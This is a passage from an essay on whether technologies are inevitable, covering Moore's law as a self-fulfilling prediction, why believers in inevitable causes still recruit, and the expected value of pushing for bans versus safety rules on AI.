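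The belief can also discourage opposition. MIT Technology Review's *Prophets of Inevitability* (1998) warned that people who ought to help decide how schools, clinics and workplaces use technology would see no point in trying. It quoted a *Forbes* report on electronic tracking that concluded, "Let the chips fall where they may." The European Union did introduce a strict data protection law twenty years later, but tracking has also become far more common. Oldenburg and Papyshev find a similar fatalism among some critics of AI, who believe its harms are too deeply rooted for regulation to help.

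Moore's law is the standard example of a self-fulfilling prediction. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, predicted that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling every year for about a decade. The Computer History Museum traces his article to an internal document meant to encourage customers to use the most advanced chips, and says that the prediction came to guide executives worldwide. Van Gerven's *Gordon Moore (1929-2023) saw the future* quotes Moore as saying that it "almost drove the semiconductor industry rather than just recording its progress". A company that expects its rivals to double the density of their chips in two years has to plan to do the same.

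The history is less tidy than this account suggests. Mollick (2006) shows that "Moore's law" has referred to several different predictions:

| Version | Doubling time | Growth over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Moore in 1965 | 12 months | 1,024-fold |
| Popular version | 18 months | 102-fold |
| Moore in 1975 | 24 months | 32-fold |
| Actual density of memory chips, late 1970s to mid-1990s | 26 months | 25-fold |

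Companies can't have been aiming at all of these. Mollick also found that a famous graph of the trend left out the chips of 1965 to 1968, which would have fallen below the line. Moore doubted that anybody was planning a business around his prediction in 1975, when chips had already been improving rapidly for more than fifteen years. Mollick still thinks the law became self-fulfilling later, but he gives foreign competition much of the credit for keeping up the pace. Tuomi goes further in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law*, arguing that the law was never accurate and did not drive the industry, which grew quickly because of unusual economic conditions.

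The prediction therefore probably helped chip companies coordinate once it was famous, but there is little evidence that it caused the growth. Nobody can compare the industry with one that developed without the prediction. The wider research on expectations has a similar weakness. Pollock and Williams, in *The Business of Expectations*, describe it as tracing how particular technologies emerged and what their promoters did. Such case studies can show that a promise influenced a decision, but not how often promises succeed. In the 1960s many people in aviation expected supersonic airliners to take over long-distance travel, but they never did, and Concorde made its last flight in 2003.

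If a claim of inevitability comes true because people believed it, the outcome was not inevitable when they first heard the claim, since someone might have persuaded them otherwise.

### Why believers still recruit

Drago observes that people who think their cause is certain to win seldom act as if it were. In Drago's view, anyone who really believed this would not need to do anything. Marx called the workers' revolution a law of history, but wrote a pamphlet urging workers to start it. Calvin taught that God had already chosen who would be saved, yet preached constantly. Mechanize says full automation is inevitable, but advertises for engineers to help bring it about.

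Even if a cause is certain to win, it can still gain from help. More soldiers can help an army that is sure of victory end the war sooner and with fewer deaths. Marx made this kind of argument in the preface to *Capital*, where he wrote that a society can't skip the stages of its development but can shorten and ease the birth pangs. Calvinists have an answer much like Chrysippus's, that preaching is the means by which God saves those he has chosen.

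Mechanize can therefore recruit without contradicting itself, but it can't also tell engineers that refusing would make no difference. If hiring ten engineers would bring full automation forward by a week, their refusal would delay it by a week.

### Bans that fail

People can also make the opposite mistake of ignoring real constraints. Barnett and colleagues give the example of Catholic monarchies in the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, which tried to control printing through licences and censorship but failed to stop the growth of Protestantism. A ban that fails uses up effort and public support that could have gone to something more achievable. It may also drive the work into secrecy or leave it to the people who care least about the danger. boyd dislikes deterministic claims but is equally dismissive of the idea that any future is possible. Some futures are much more likely than others,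 and she thinks people should ask how a given action changes the odds.

For example, suppose campaigners have enough support to push for either a ban or safety rules, but not both. The ban would be worth 10 if it worked. The rules would be worth 3 and have a 60 per cent chance of passing, which makes them worth 1.8 on average. The ban is the better choice only if its chance of working is above 18 per cent. Campaigners who put that chance at 50 per cent when it is really 5 will choose the ban and get 0.5 on average instead of 1.8. If the chance is really 40 per cent, campaigners who put it at zero because they think the technology is inevitable will choose the rules and get 1.8 on average instead of 4.

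The mistake of assuming inevitability is harder to discover, because people who never attempt a ban don't find out whether it would have worked. But they could learn something from a temporary one. If rival AI companies all stopped training new models for a month and let inspectors check, both sides would have a better estimate of the chance that a permanent ban would work, with fairly little disruption.
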